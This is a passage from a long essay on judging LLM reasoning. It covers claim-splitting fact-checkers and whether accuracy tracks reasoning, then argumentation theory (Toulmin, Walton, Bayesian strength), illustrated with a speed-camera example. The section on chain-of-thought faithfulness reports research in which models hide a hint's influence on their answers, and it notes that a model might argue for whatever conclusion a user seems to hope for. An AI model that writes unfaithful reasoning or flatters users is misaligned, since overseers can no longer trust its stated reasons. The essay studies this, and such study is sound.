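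The method adds context about who or what a claim refers to. "The cameras worked" might become "the 40 speed cameras that the town installed in January 2025 prevented crashes". This version stands alone but omits the premises. To keep the inference, the rewrite would have to put the whole argument in one sentence, such as "the fall from 200 crashes in 2024 to 150 in 2025 shows that those cameras prevented crashes". Few documents, if any, will discuss that exact inference, so a checker that searches for a supporting page will probably mark it unsupported whether the reasoning is good or bad.

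A checker can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason when a claim has lost its context. Metropolitansky and Larson compared each extracted claim with a version that had all its context restored. For 7 to 10% of claims, depending on the extractor and search engine, both versions were supported, but the evidence for the shorter one did not support the fuller one. Their example is "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A page about a Miller who designs buildings would support the shorter claim but not the fuller one.

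### How many claims a text contains

The number of claims in a text depends heavily on who or what splits it. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, applied several methods to the same 6,000 biographies. One existing prompt produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another 32.9. Their own method, which follows Bertrand Russell's idea that an atomic fact gives a property of one thing or a relation between things, produced 43.5. The gap is wider on general questions. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extractors, all using the same underlying model, on the same 396 chatbot answers. VeriScore produced 7,475 claims, and a method called DnD produced 29,036.

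People also disagree about how to split a text into facts. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) ask how many facts there are in "The dog was brown and very tall". They had two people split three German administrative documents using the same detailed guidelines, and compared the results with those of several language models. The annotators differed especially over sentences with "and" or "if", and the models sometimes left conditions out. Three documents is a small sample, but losing a condition can seriously distort an argument. For example, shortening "the cameras worked if traffic stayed the same" to "the cameras worked" removes the caution from the claim.

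For biographies, the count turns out to matter less than one might expect. The average FActScore that Wanner and colleagues obtained was 33.0% with the coarsest splitter and also 33.0% with the finest. An argument is different because a single conclusion may rest on many premises. If a checker accepts n premises and rejects the conclusion, the score is:

factual precision = n / (n + 1)

If a fact-checker counts the conclusion as one more claim, an argument with true premises and a bad conclusion scores 67% with two premises, 80% with four, and 90% with nine. The more finely an extractor splits the premises, the less a bad conclusion lowers the score.

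### Three scores for the same inference

Suppose an extractor takes two facts from the speed-camera text: the town installed 40 cameras in January 2025, and its crashes fell from 200 in 2024 to 150 in 2025. The town's records support both. The score then depends on how the fact-checker handles the conclusion that the cameras prevented crashes.

| Treatment of the conclusion | Score |
|---|---|
| The extractor drops it as unverifiable | 2/2 (100%) |
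| The checker accepts it because a separate study found that the cameras worked | 3/3 (100%) |
| The checker finds no support for it | 2/3 (67%) |

The text and its reasoning are the same in every row. In the second row, the text gets credit for a study it never mentions. If that study appeared a month after the first check, the score would rise from 67% to 100% without any change to the text. The 67% doesn't measure the reasoning either, because a careful argument for a conclusion nobody else had published would get the same score. None of these scores depends on whether the crash figures support the conclusion.

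The defender can answer that the extractor still listed the wrong sentence. It should have listed "these figures show that the cameras worked", and the checker should have compared the conclusion with the figures instead of looking for outside evidence. A competent checker would then reject the sentence because the figures don't support the conclusion.

### Carroll's regress

An old puzzle seems to rule this out. In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", published in the journal *Mind* in 1895, Lewis Carroll has the two characters discuss a short argument from geometry:

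- **A:** Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z:** The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept it. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z, so Achilles needs another premise, D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later Achilles is still adding premises, and by the Tortoise's count there are a thousand and one.

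Carroll left the moral unstated, but readers usually conclude that a rule of inference does a different job from a premise. However many premises are listed, someone still has to draw the conclusion from them, and adding the rule as another premise doesn't do that.

A checker that verifies sentences one by one is in a similar position. Suppose the camera text also said that whenever crashes fall by a quarter after a town installs cameras, the cameras prevented crashes. This added premise helps because it makes the argument valid and gives the checker a false generalisation to reject, though it is difficult to find a premise that the writer left unstated. But if every sentence were true, including the added premise and the conclusion, a perfect score still would not show whether the writer had reached the conclusion from those premises or from something irrelevant.

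Despite the regress, the defender is right that "these premises support this conclusion" can be true or false, and that a grader can judge which. Achilles fails because the Tortoise refuses to infer anything, however many premises Achilles writes down. A grader who can infer can read A, B and Z and report that Z follows, without adding a premise.

To check an inference, however, the grader has to give up most of the claim-by-claim method. It must read the premises and the conclusion together, and test the conclusion against the premises instead of an outside source. If the argument is strong but not valid, the grader must also consider relevant facts that the text omits. A grader that does all this is judging an argument, and recording its verdict as one more claim only changes how the score is calculated, by giving the inference the same weight as the claim about which month the town installed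 the cameras.

A checker can judge a claim whole without losing accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested this on short claims that came with the relevant evidence, including some that required combining facts from several documents. They used two models as checkers, and both did better overall when judging whole claims than when using TriQua or the two other splitting methods. The larger model's F1 score was 86.2% for whole claims and 85.9% with TriQua, and the smaller model's was 87.6% and 83.5%.

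### Links between claims and evidence

Some methods keep claim-by-claim checking but add relations to it. D-FActScore groups claims by person, and DoveScore compares the order of events. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FACTREASONER*, go further and use logical relations. FactReasoner works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims and rewrites them so that they stand alone.
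2. A search retrieves passages about each claim from Wikipedia or Google.
3. A language model compares claims with passages, and in one version passages with each other. It decides whether one statement entails the other, contradicts it or does neither, and attaches a probability to that label.
4. A probabilistic model combines all these links into a probability that each claim is true. Before any links, a claim starts at 50% and a passage at 99%.

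In one of their examples, a first passage entails a claim with probability 0.8 and a second contradicts it with probability 0.9. If both passages are taken as certain, the calculation is:

weight for "true" = 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08  
weight for "false" = 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18  
probability that the claim is true = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31

Allowing for the 1% doubt about each passage raises this to 0.32, so the claim counts as unsupported. A third passage then contradicts the second, which makes the second less credible and raises the claim's probability to 0.59.

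On 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels, FactReasoner reached an F1 score of 0.83 with Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.73 for FActScore's method using the same model. Most of the improvement came from comparing every claim with every passage. Links between passages added almost nothing, because most of the linked passages were equivalent to each other. On questions without human labels, FactReasoner scored close to its competitors, so it is unclear how far the advantage extends beyond biographies.

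FactReasoner doesn't link an answer's claims to each other. In the speed-camera text, it would use the retrieved passages to give the crash figures and the conclusion separate probabilities. The language model could still end up assessing the inference if a retrieved passage contained the same crash figures. If it then labelled that passage as entailing the conclusion, it would be making the *post hoc* mistake itself.

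Adding links between claims would not be enough, because entailment and contradiction are the wrong relations for this argument. The fact that crashes fell just as much in neighbouring towns neither entails nor contradicts the conclusion that the cameras worked, so the correct label is "neither" and the fact would not affect the result. The fact matters because it weakens the connection between the town's crash figures and the conclusion, but each FactReasoner link joins only two statements. FactReasoner's probabilities do not measure argument strength either. The 0.8 in the example is only the language model's confidence that "entails" is the right label.

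## Does a correct answer show good reasoning?

Many tests of reasoning score only the final answer, on the assumption that a model that reasons badly will get more questions wrong. But accuracy can stand in for the quality of the reasoning only if good reasoning usually leads to right answers and bad reasoning rarely does.

The speed-camera case could violate both conditions. Suppose the neighbouring towns had lowered their speed limits, and the conclusion of the *post hoc* argument was true. A second model, which knows about the neighbouring towns' crashes but not their speed limits, might wrongly conclude that the cameras probably made no difference. It reasoned better from what it knew than the first model did, but a test that scores only answers would fail it and pass the first model.

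### Equal accuracy, unequal reasoning

A model's accuracy combines the right answers it reasoned its way to with those it reached some other way:

accuracy = g × a + (1 − g) × b

Here g is the share of questions on which the model reasons well, a is how often its well-reasoned answers are right, and b is how often its badly reasoned answers are right.

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, and both are right 90% of the time when they reason well. The first reasons well on 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, so its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. The second reasons well on 20% and answers "yes" to the rest. "Yes" is right for 70% of those, so its accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 74%. The first model reasons well three times as often, but both have the same accuracy.

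Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, separately counted verdicts that were right for the wrong reasons. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, checked 47 news stories that it had written itself. It gave the right verdict on 36, but its reasoning was wrong in five of those. Because every story contained at least one falsehood, a checker that called them all false without reading them would have got all 47 right.

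One remedy is to score each answer separately for truthfulness and soundness of reasoning, as Gultekin, Rossi Reich and colleagues (2025) do in *A Two-Dimensional Evaluation Framework for Factual and Reasoning Assessment of LLMs*. They apply the method to questions about Italian asylum proceedings, where conclusions have to rest on evidence. An answer might describe the conditions in an applicant's country accurately, but conclude without further argument that this applicant would be in danger. Another might reason carefully from an outdated report. A single combined score could be the same for both, even though the first answer has a weak argument and the second relies on outdated facts.

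### Predicting human rights judgments

Law is a good test of whether accuracy and reasoning go together, because courts publish their reasons as well as their decisions. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) collected 30 recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of each case and asked it to assess them and predict whether the Court had found a violation.

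The Court normally analyses such cases in four steps. It asks whether the state interfered with the applicant's freedom of expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Raina and colleagues tried three prompts that gave the model different amounts of help with these steps. Three senior law students then compared 60 of the model's assessments, drawn from 22 of the cases, with the Court's own. They rated how comprehensively the model covered each step from 1 to 5, or 0 if the step was missing.

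| Prompt | Help with the reasoning | Average comprehensiveness | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-curated | None | 3.95 | 82% |
| Guide | Steps that the model worked out from the Court's official guide | 4.22 | 77% |
| Expert | Steps written out by a legal expert | 4.45 | 77% |

The expert's prompt produced the most comprehensive reasoning but did not produce more correct predictions. The Court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would have matched the two prompts with help and got one fewer case right than the prompt without help. Across the 60 assessments, comprehensiveness barely correlated with correct prediction (0.08). The average comprehensiveness score was 4.27 for assessments with correct predictions and 4.20 for those with wrong ones.

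This is weaker evidence than it looks. The students' ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all were near the top of the scale, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09. Ratings that barely distinguish one assessment from another can't correlate strongly with anything. With 60 assessments, a measured correlation of 0.08 is also compatible with a true correlation from about −0.2 to 0.3, so the study can't rule out a modest link between reasoning and accuracy. It does show that 77% accuracy was possible without any reasoning.

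A comprehensive assessment, one that covers everything the Court covered, can still draw the wrong conclusion. In a case about printouts sent to a Turkish prisoner, one of the model's assessments found strong support for the view that the interference was unlawful. An unlawful interference is a violation, so the model should have either found a violation or explained why there wasn't one, but it moved on to the next step.

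The same case shows how a sound argument could have reached a wrong answer. The Court accepted that the interference was lawful partly because neither side disputed it, but the facts given to the model did not mention this. A careful reader of those facts could have disagreed with the Court without making any mistake in reasoning.

Checking the model's references would not have exposed these problems. Every paragraph number it cited was real, and it cited most of the available paragraphs that the Court had relied on. It also cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the Court's 13.

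### Errors that follow a pattern

Scoring only answers also treats all wrong answers alike, although some errors are random and others come from a predictable mistake in reasoning. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used a psychological theory to tell them apart. The erotetic theory of reasoning (from the Greek for "question") holds that people treat a list of possibilities as a question and treat the next piece of information as an answer to it. This saves effort, but it can make them discard a possibility too soon. Consider this problem about a card game:

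- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.
- Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

About 60% of people say yes. But John could have a queen and a fourth player a jack, while Sally also has a king and Mary has no ace. According to the theory, people go wrong as follows:

1. They keep two possibilities in mind, one with Mary's ace and a king, the other with John's queen and a jack.
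2. They learn that Sally has a king. This matches part of the first possibility and nothing in the second, so they take it as the answer and drop the second.
3. Only the first possibility remains, and it includes Mary's ace.

People can recover by asking a further question, such as whether John might still have a queen, which brings the second possibility back.

Because the theory has a precise mathematical form, a program can generate new problems and predict the fallacy in each. Richardson and colleagues produced 383 problems this way and presented them as puzzles about subjects such as alchemy or newly discovered planets. They asked 38 models what, if anything, followed from the premises. Another model translated each answer into logical notation, and a logic program checked whether the premises guaranteed it. For each model, they then calculated:

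fallacy rate = wrong answers that the theory predicts / all wrong answers

On average, 40.6% of a model's answers were logically correct. This share had no correlation with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The fallacy rate had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the rating, where 1 would mean that the two put the models in the same order. So higher-rated models were wrong about as often as the others, but a larger share of their errors were ones that the theory predicts for people.

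For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received two premises about which objects were visible to the naked eye. The first was that moon 2 either was or was not visible, which is always true. The second was that either asteroid B or moon 2 was visible. The model concluded that moon 2 was visible, but the premises would also be true if only asteroid B were visible. The theory predicts this error because moon 2 appears in both premises.

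The order of the premises doesn't affect what follows from them, but it did affect the models' answers. Reversing the order turned half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies into correct answers, and the effect was statistically significant for most of the models. A model that solves a problem in one order and fails it in the other probably didn't reach the right answer by reliable reasoning.

These results don't show that capable models are bad at logic, because Richardson and colleagues built every problem to provoke a fallacy, and their example prompts tell the model to answer immediately. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, and those that could reason before answering were limited to 2,400 tokens of reasoning. The definition of a correct answer was also loose enough that a model would have passed by merely repeating a premise. Models and people may make the same errors through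 different reasoning processes, since the fallacy rate only describes a pattern in the answers.

### Answers under challenge

Another way to look behind a correct answer is to argue with it. Abbasloo (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, proposes a method called SIEV, which borrows the idea of thesis, antithesis and synthesis from the philosophical tradition of Hegel. It has three steps:

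1. **Thesis:** The model answers a question and explains its reasoning.
2. **Antithesis:** A second copy of the model criticises the answer and proposes a better one.
3. **Synthesis:** The first copy reads the criticism and updates its answer.

SIEV can use the questions from any existing test. Abbasloo applied it to 21 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Both tests had become too easy to show differences between the best models, but the gaps were large after the challenge. On GSM8K, OpenAI's o3 fell from 97.1% to 93.6%, and its GPT-5-chat fell from 96.4% to 56.2%. On MMLU, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B both started at about 85%, but o3-mini finished at 83.8% and Llama at 58.3%. Every model's average accuracy fell after the challenge.

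Abbasloo also combines accuracy after the challenge with a measure of opposition:

dialectic score = S × (0.7 + 0.3 × O)

Here S is the accuracy after the third step and O is the share of questions on which the second copy proposed a different answer. For GPT-5-chat on GSM8K, S was 56.2% and O was 85.2%, giving a score of 53.7%.

A model that understands why its answer is right should be able to defend it, so a fall of 40 points is informative. But SIEV may measure how a model behaves in a debate more than how well it reasons. The second copy is told to challenge the answer even if it is correct. The first copy's prompt doesn't mention this. It presents the criticism as help and asks for an updated answer, so a model that tends to defer to others will do badly even if its original reasoning was good.

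A model could come close to the top score without considering any objections. If GPT-5-chat had ignored every criticism and repeated its first answer, its dialectic score would have been 96.4 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.852) = 92.1%. The highest score on GSM8K was o3's 92.3%.

The opposition measure has a similar problem. A maths problem has one right answer, so when the first copy gets it right, the second can only disagree by proposing a wrong one. GPT-5 nano's second copy opposed the first on only 15.5% of questions. This lowered the model's score from 84.4% to 63.0%, even though declining to argue for a wrong answer isn't a failure of reasoning.

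SIEV's results also depend on which model writes the criticism. GPT-5's accuracy after the challenge was between 5.4 and 14 points higher when a different model wrote it. SIEV scores only final answers, so it doesn't check whether the criticism was good or whether the final argument dealt with it. Abbasloo acknowledges both limits and suggests adding human judges. For now, SIEV is best understood as a test of whether a model keeps a correct answer when challenged.

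### The written argument and the process behind it

The argument that a model writes may also have little to do with how it reached its answer. Many models now write a chain of thought, a series of steps before the final answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. An argument can be good or bad whether or not it is faithful, so faithfulness has to be tested separately.

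The most common test asks a model a question twice, the second time with a hint that favours one answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports this test on 12 open models with six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged its influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Young cites 2025 results from Yanda Chen and colleagues, who found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

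A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Users often read only the final answer, and someone who graded only that would have missed most of the acknowledgements.

These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three methods to the same 10,276 answers that hints had changed. A keyword search classified 74.4% of them as faithful, and a combination of keywords and judge models classified 82.6% as faithful. Claude Sonnet 4, which applied a stricter standard about the hint's role in the reasoning, classified 69.7% as faithful. Differences of a few points between models or studies therefore mean little.

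A different test plants an error in the reasoning and looks for its effects. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, gave 12 open models the opening of a flawed argument, as if the models had written it themselves, and let them continue. They called a result faithful if it met two conditions:

- **Consistency:** The reasoning and the answer take the same position, or the text explains any change of position. This has to hold both with and without the planted argument.
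- **Influence:** The planted argument changes the position of the model's later reasoning or of its answer.

By this definition, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. The most common failure was inconsistency after the planted error. For example, a model might continue the flawed argument and then give the right answer without explaining the change, so the written argument doesn't support the answer. Models also sometimes followed the planted argument consistently to a wrong answer. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, Han and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy and faithfulness (a correlation of 0.09).

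The 49.7% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary answers come with misleading explanations. Taken literally, the influence condition fails even a model that spots the planted error, points it out and returns to its original answer, as a good reasoner should. The results also varied by task, from 24% faithful in writing code to 70% in legal questions.

How well a chain of thought reflects a model's reasoning also depends on the question's difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still writing. On easy MMLU questions, the probes could identify the answer long before a monitor that read the text could. The rest of the chain of thought contributed little to the answer, and stopping early cut its length by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On hard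 graduate-level science questions, stopping early cut the length by only up to 30%, which suggests that the models were still working out the answer as they wrote.

This fits earlier findings by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the role of written reasoning to task difficulty. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives no single rate of faithfulness. Written reasoning is more likely to reflect the model's real process on hard problems than on easy ones, and less likely to when something in the prompt, such as the user's opinion, has influenced the answer.

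### What a score for the written argument can establish

A grader can still judge the written argument without knowing where it came from. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid however its author found it, and a resident who wants to know whether the cameras worked needs good evidence more than an account of the model's internal workings. Raina and colleagues took this approach with GPT-5.4, which used about 1,700 to 3,500 tokens of hidden reasoning per case. They scored only the published assessment and compared the hidden reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't release, to a student's notes during an exam or a court's private deliberations.

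Such a score can show whether the stated premises support the conclusion, but not whether the model would reach the same conclusion from the same premises next time, or whether something else influenced its answer. If the model agrees that the cameras worked only because the resident seems to hope they did, it may write an equally persuasive argument against them for a resident who dislikes them.

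Unfaithful reasoning matters little when the argument is valid, since no omitted fact can make it invalid. It matters more for an argument like the speed-camera one, because a model that picks a conclusion first and then looks for support may well leave out facts against it. A grader who knows about the neighbouring towns can spot the omission from the text alone, but one who doesn't would need to test the model.

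*Position* (2026) describes a test in which the tester changes whatever the model gave as its decisive reason and checks whether the answer changes too. If the model's stated reason is the fall from 200 crashes to 150, the tester can change the second figure to 200 and ask again. If the model still concludes that the cameras worked, the fall in crashes did not decide its answer.

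## What makes an argument good?

A grader who ignores how a model reached its answer still needs a standard for judging the written argument. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several, and an argument can meet one and fail another. An argument's score therefore depends on the standard used, even if the score's designers never named it.

### Guaranteed conclusions

Validity is the strictest standard, but it guarantees the conclusion only if the premises are true. When the premises are uncertain, the doubts can add up:

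chance that the conclusion is false ≤ sum of the chances that each premise is false

If a valid argument has four premises and each is 95% certain, its conclusion could be as little as 80% certain.

The philosopher J. Anthony Blair explains in *Judging Arguments* that most good everyday arguments are defeasible (new facts can overturn them) rather than valid. His examples include appeals to authority and moral arguments from rules that have exceptions.

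One can always make a defeasible argument valid by adding the premise that if the stated reasons are true, so is the conclusion, but that premise may be false. Blair's example is the argument that a man will be late for dinner because his train is late. The added premise would be "if his train is late, he will be late for dinner", which is false if dinner is late too. Changing "will" to "will probably" makes the premise more plausible, but the argument then depends on whether "probably" is justified, which a test of validity can't determine.

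Likewise, adding a premise to make the speed-camera answer valid only moves the weakness from the inference to that premise, and the grader still has to judge how serious the weakness is.

Blair reports that another philosopher, David Hitchcock, would treat the missing link as a rule of inference rather than a premise, because adding it as a premise starts the same regress as in Carroll's puzzle.

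### Toulmin's model

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin treats the rule as a separate part of an argument. He imagines a person who makes a claim and has to defend it. A challenger can ask "What have you got to go on?", which calls for facts, or "How do you get there?", which calls for a warrant, a general rule that permits the step from facts of that kind to a claim of that kind.

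In one of Toulmin's examples, a prosecutor claims that Wilkinson broke the traffic laws. Two policemen are ready to testify that they timed him at 45 miles per hour in a built-up area. The warrant is that anyone who drives faster than 30 there has committed an offence. If someone doubts the warrant, testimony from a third policeman who timed Wilkinson won't help, because it is only more evidence of his speed.

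Toulmin's full model has six parts, which Hitchcock and Verheij (2006) set out in order in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Toulmin. Toulmin himself called the grounds "data".

| Part | What it does | Speed-camera example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | The cameras prevented crashes |
| Grounds | Give the facts behind it | Crashes fell from 200 to 150 after the town installed cameras |
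| Warrant | Permits the step from grounds to claim | When crashes fall sharply after a town installs cameras, one may take it that the cameras prevented some of them |
| Backing | Gives a reason to trust the warrant | Studies that compare towns with and without cameras |
| Qualifier | Says how firmly the claim holds | Presumably |
| Rebuttal | Names conditions that would set the warrant aside | Unless crashes fell as much in similar towns without cameras |

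The model's answer contains only the claim and the grounds. The fact about the neighbouring towns belongs in the rebuttal, because it means we can no longer infer the claim from the grounds.

According to *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*, a reference entry from CNRS, the French national research organisation, a qualifier should reflect specific rebuttals and do more than soften a claim. For example, "The cameras presumably helped, unless crashes fell as much elsewhere" would be a reasonable answer from someone who didn't have the figures for other towns. Someone with those figures would have to withdraw the claim or find better grounds.

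Toulmin's model identifies the parts of an argument but doesn't grade them. A grader also has to supply the parts the writer left out, and a generous grader might supply "presumably" where a harsh one would supply "certainly". The parts can also be hard to tell apart because, as Toulmin concedes, one sentence may serve as both grounds and warrant. "Crashes fall when towns install cameras" can be read as a report of what happened elsewhere or as a rule that permits a conclusion about this town. Hitchcock and Verheij cite James Klumpp, an argumentation teacher, who found that students have great difficulty separating the two. Benchmarks built on Toulmin's model face the same problem.

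Toulmin also held that the right backing depends on the field. A lawyer can back a warrant with a statute, while a road-safety researcher needs evidence about roads. Critics object that this leads to relativism, because each field could set whatever standards it liked and outsiders would have no grounds to criticize them. A council's press office, for example, could then count any fall in crashes after an installation as proof of success. Hitchcock and Verheij describe a reply from James Freeman, who would classify warrants by how people can establish their reliability. On this view, a warrant about what reduces crashes needs empirical support whether a researcher or a press officer uses it.

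### Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises

Ralph Johnson and Blair proposed a simpler method. Their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* came out in 1977, and the two went on to champion informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, as a field of its own, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*. They apply three tests to an argument:

- **Acceptability:** the reader has good reason to believe each premise.
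- **Relevance:** each premise counts for or against the conclusion.
- **Sufficiency:** the premises together give enough support to make the conclusion reasonable to accept.

An argument that fails one of these tests commits a matching fallacy. *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, Hitchcock's (2014) review of Blair's collected papers, lists the three fallacies as problematic premise, irrelevant reason and hasty conclusion. The speed-camera answer passes the first two tests, because the town's records support its figures and a fall in crashes is relevant to whether cameras work. It fails the third, so it commits the fallacy of hasty conclusion.

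Acceptability takes the place of truth because readers often can't establish what is true. It differs from acceptance, as *The Social Epistemology of Argument* stresses, because it depends on what people have good reason to believe, not on what they do believe. A rumour that crashes rose in 2025 would not be acceptable even if the whole town believed it. A misprint in the official records could be acceptable to a resident who had no way of spotting it. Johnson proposed a separate requirement that each premise be true. A student's comment in teaching notes from McMaster University gives a reason for this: an argument with false premises could otherwise count as good.

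Scoring truthfulness and reasoning separately avoids a choice between truth and acceptability. A model that repeats the misprint should lose marks for truthfulness but not for reasoning.

Sufficiency matters most for the speed-camera answer, but it is the vaguest of the tests because it doesn't specify how much support is enough. In *Argument and Its Uses*, Blair (2004) says a good argument's grounds should be adequate for its purpose. A council deciding whether to keep its 40 cameras for another year might need less evidence than a government planning to install 40,000. Two graders could agree on every fact and still disagree about sufficiency if they had different decisions in mind, so a rubric that uses this test should name the decision. In *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair argued that the three tests still have a place after 30 years of criticism, but in "much-modified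 roles".

### Walton's critical questions

A grader who recognises the type of argument can ask more specific questions. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued common types, which he called argumentation schemes, and gave each its own list of critical questions. Walton, in *Fundamentals of Critical Argumentation* (2006), includes a scheme for arguments from correlation to cause. Its premise is that A and B are positively correlated, and its conclusion is that A causes B. The critical questions are, in short:

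1. Is the correlation real?
2. Is there reason to think that it is more than a coincidence?
3. Could a third factor be causing both A and B?

Walton illustrates each question with a real case. Almost all of the 18 arthritis patients in one study believed the weather strongly affected their pain, but 15 months of records showed no such pattern. A study of 141 countries found more infant deaths where military spending took a larger share of the economy, and a statistician replied that the same method could link infant deaths to eating bananas. In a third case, pet owners did better than other people on several measures of health and social skill. Perhaps people with good social qualities are both healthier and more likely to get a pet.

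In the speed-camera answer, A is the installation of the cameras and B is the fall in crashes. The answer fails the second question because crashes fell just as much where there were no cameras, so the timing gives no reason to think the cameras were responsible. The fall probably wasn't random variation. If crashes happened independently and at a steady rate, a fall from 200 to 150 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the cause may have had nothing to do with the cameras, in which case the timing was still a coincidence.

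The third question doesn't quite fit. Mild weather across the region could have reduced crashes, but it wouldn't have made the council install cameras. An unusually bad 2024 would fit better, because it could have prompted the council to act and also made crashes likely to fall the next year, whatever the council did.

A grader could also argue that the answer fails the first question, because across all the towns, those with cameras did no better than those without, so there is no correlation to explain. Two graders might therefore notice the same flaw but record it under different questions. A tool that compared their answers question by question would then report a disagreement even though the graders mostly agreed.

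In *The argument from correlation to cause in science communication*, Demollin (2021) draws on several versions of the scheme and proposes eight questions. One is whether a third variable could be responsible for the correlation. That variable need not cause both A and B, so regional weather would count. Another is whether B could have caused A.

Demollin applies the scheme to a news report that Facebook addiction reduces the brain's grey matter. The study behind the report tracked 62 people and found that those who used Facebook more had less grey matter in a region linked to reward. The researchers said they couldn't tell whether heavy use led to the smaller volume or resulted from it. The news report claimed that heavy use led to the smaller volume, without ruling out the reverse.

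Theorists also disagree about how much an argument supports its conclusion before anyone asks the critical questions. Godden and Walton (2007) describe the standard view, on which a successful scheme creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, which an objector must then challenge. That may work in a debate between well-informed opponents, but a resident who asks a chatbot about cameras may not know what to object to. A grader that scores the answer for the resident would have to apply the critical questions itself.

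The philosopher Christoph Lumer objects to the schemes themselves. In *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, Lumer (2022) judges them by whether they lead people to justified beliefs, and he concludes elsewhere that many are fallacious by that standard. The correlation scheme shows why someone might think so, since a correlation alone is a poor reason to believe that one thing caused the other. Demollin's version largely avoids the problem by turning the main questions into premises, so the arguer must claim that the causal link is plausible, that no common cause explains the correlation, and that B did not cause A. A grader can check whether an answer supports each premise. The speed-camera answer would also need the premise that crashes did not fall as much elsewhere.

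### Strength as a change in belief

None of these theories measures how strong an argument is. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) uses probability to do this. In its Bayesian theory, an argument's strength depends on its content as well as its form, so two arguments of the same type can differ greatly in strength.

As before, H is the hypothesis that the cameras prevented crashes. E is now the evidence that crashes fell by at least a quarter. Bayes' rule, written here with probabilities instead of odds, gives the belief in H after learning E:

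P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

Suppose a resident starts with no leaning either way, so P(H) is 0.5. Suppose also that so large a fall has a probability of 0.9 if the cameras worked and 0.2 if they did not. Then:

P(H | E) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82

Once the resident learns about the neighbouring towns, the 0.2 becomes 0.8:

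P(H | E) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 = 0.53

The town's figures now raise the resident's belief by only three percentage points, from 0.50 to 0.53.

These likelihoods are invented, but a grader could estimate real ones. The 0.2 and the 0.8 can both come from an assumption about regional trends. Suppose that without working cameras, a large fall has a probability of 0.9 if crashes are falling across the region and 0.1 if they are not. If t is the probability of a regional fall, then:

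P(E | not H) = 0.9t + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.1 + 0.8t

Before seeing the other towns' figures, the resident might put t at one in eight, which gives 0.2. Afterwards, the resident might put it at seven in eight, which gives 0.8. Crash records from towns without cameras would help replace these guesses with data. The 0.9 for working cameras is harder to estimate, because it requires towns where someone has shown by other means that cameras worked.

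The wording of the evidence matters too. E is that crashes fell by at least a quarter. More precisely, they fell by a quarter, exactly as much as elsewhere. If cameras work, a town with cameras should do better than its neighbours, so this result is less likely if H is true. With a likelihood of 0.4 in place of 0.9, belief in the cameras drops to 0.20 / 0.60, or 0.33, so the town's figures now count against the cameras.

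The prior probability is the most personal of the numbers, and reasonable people can start from different places.

| Belief before the figures | After the town's figures | After also learning about the neighbouring towns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

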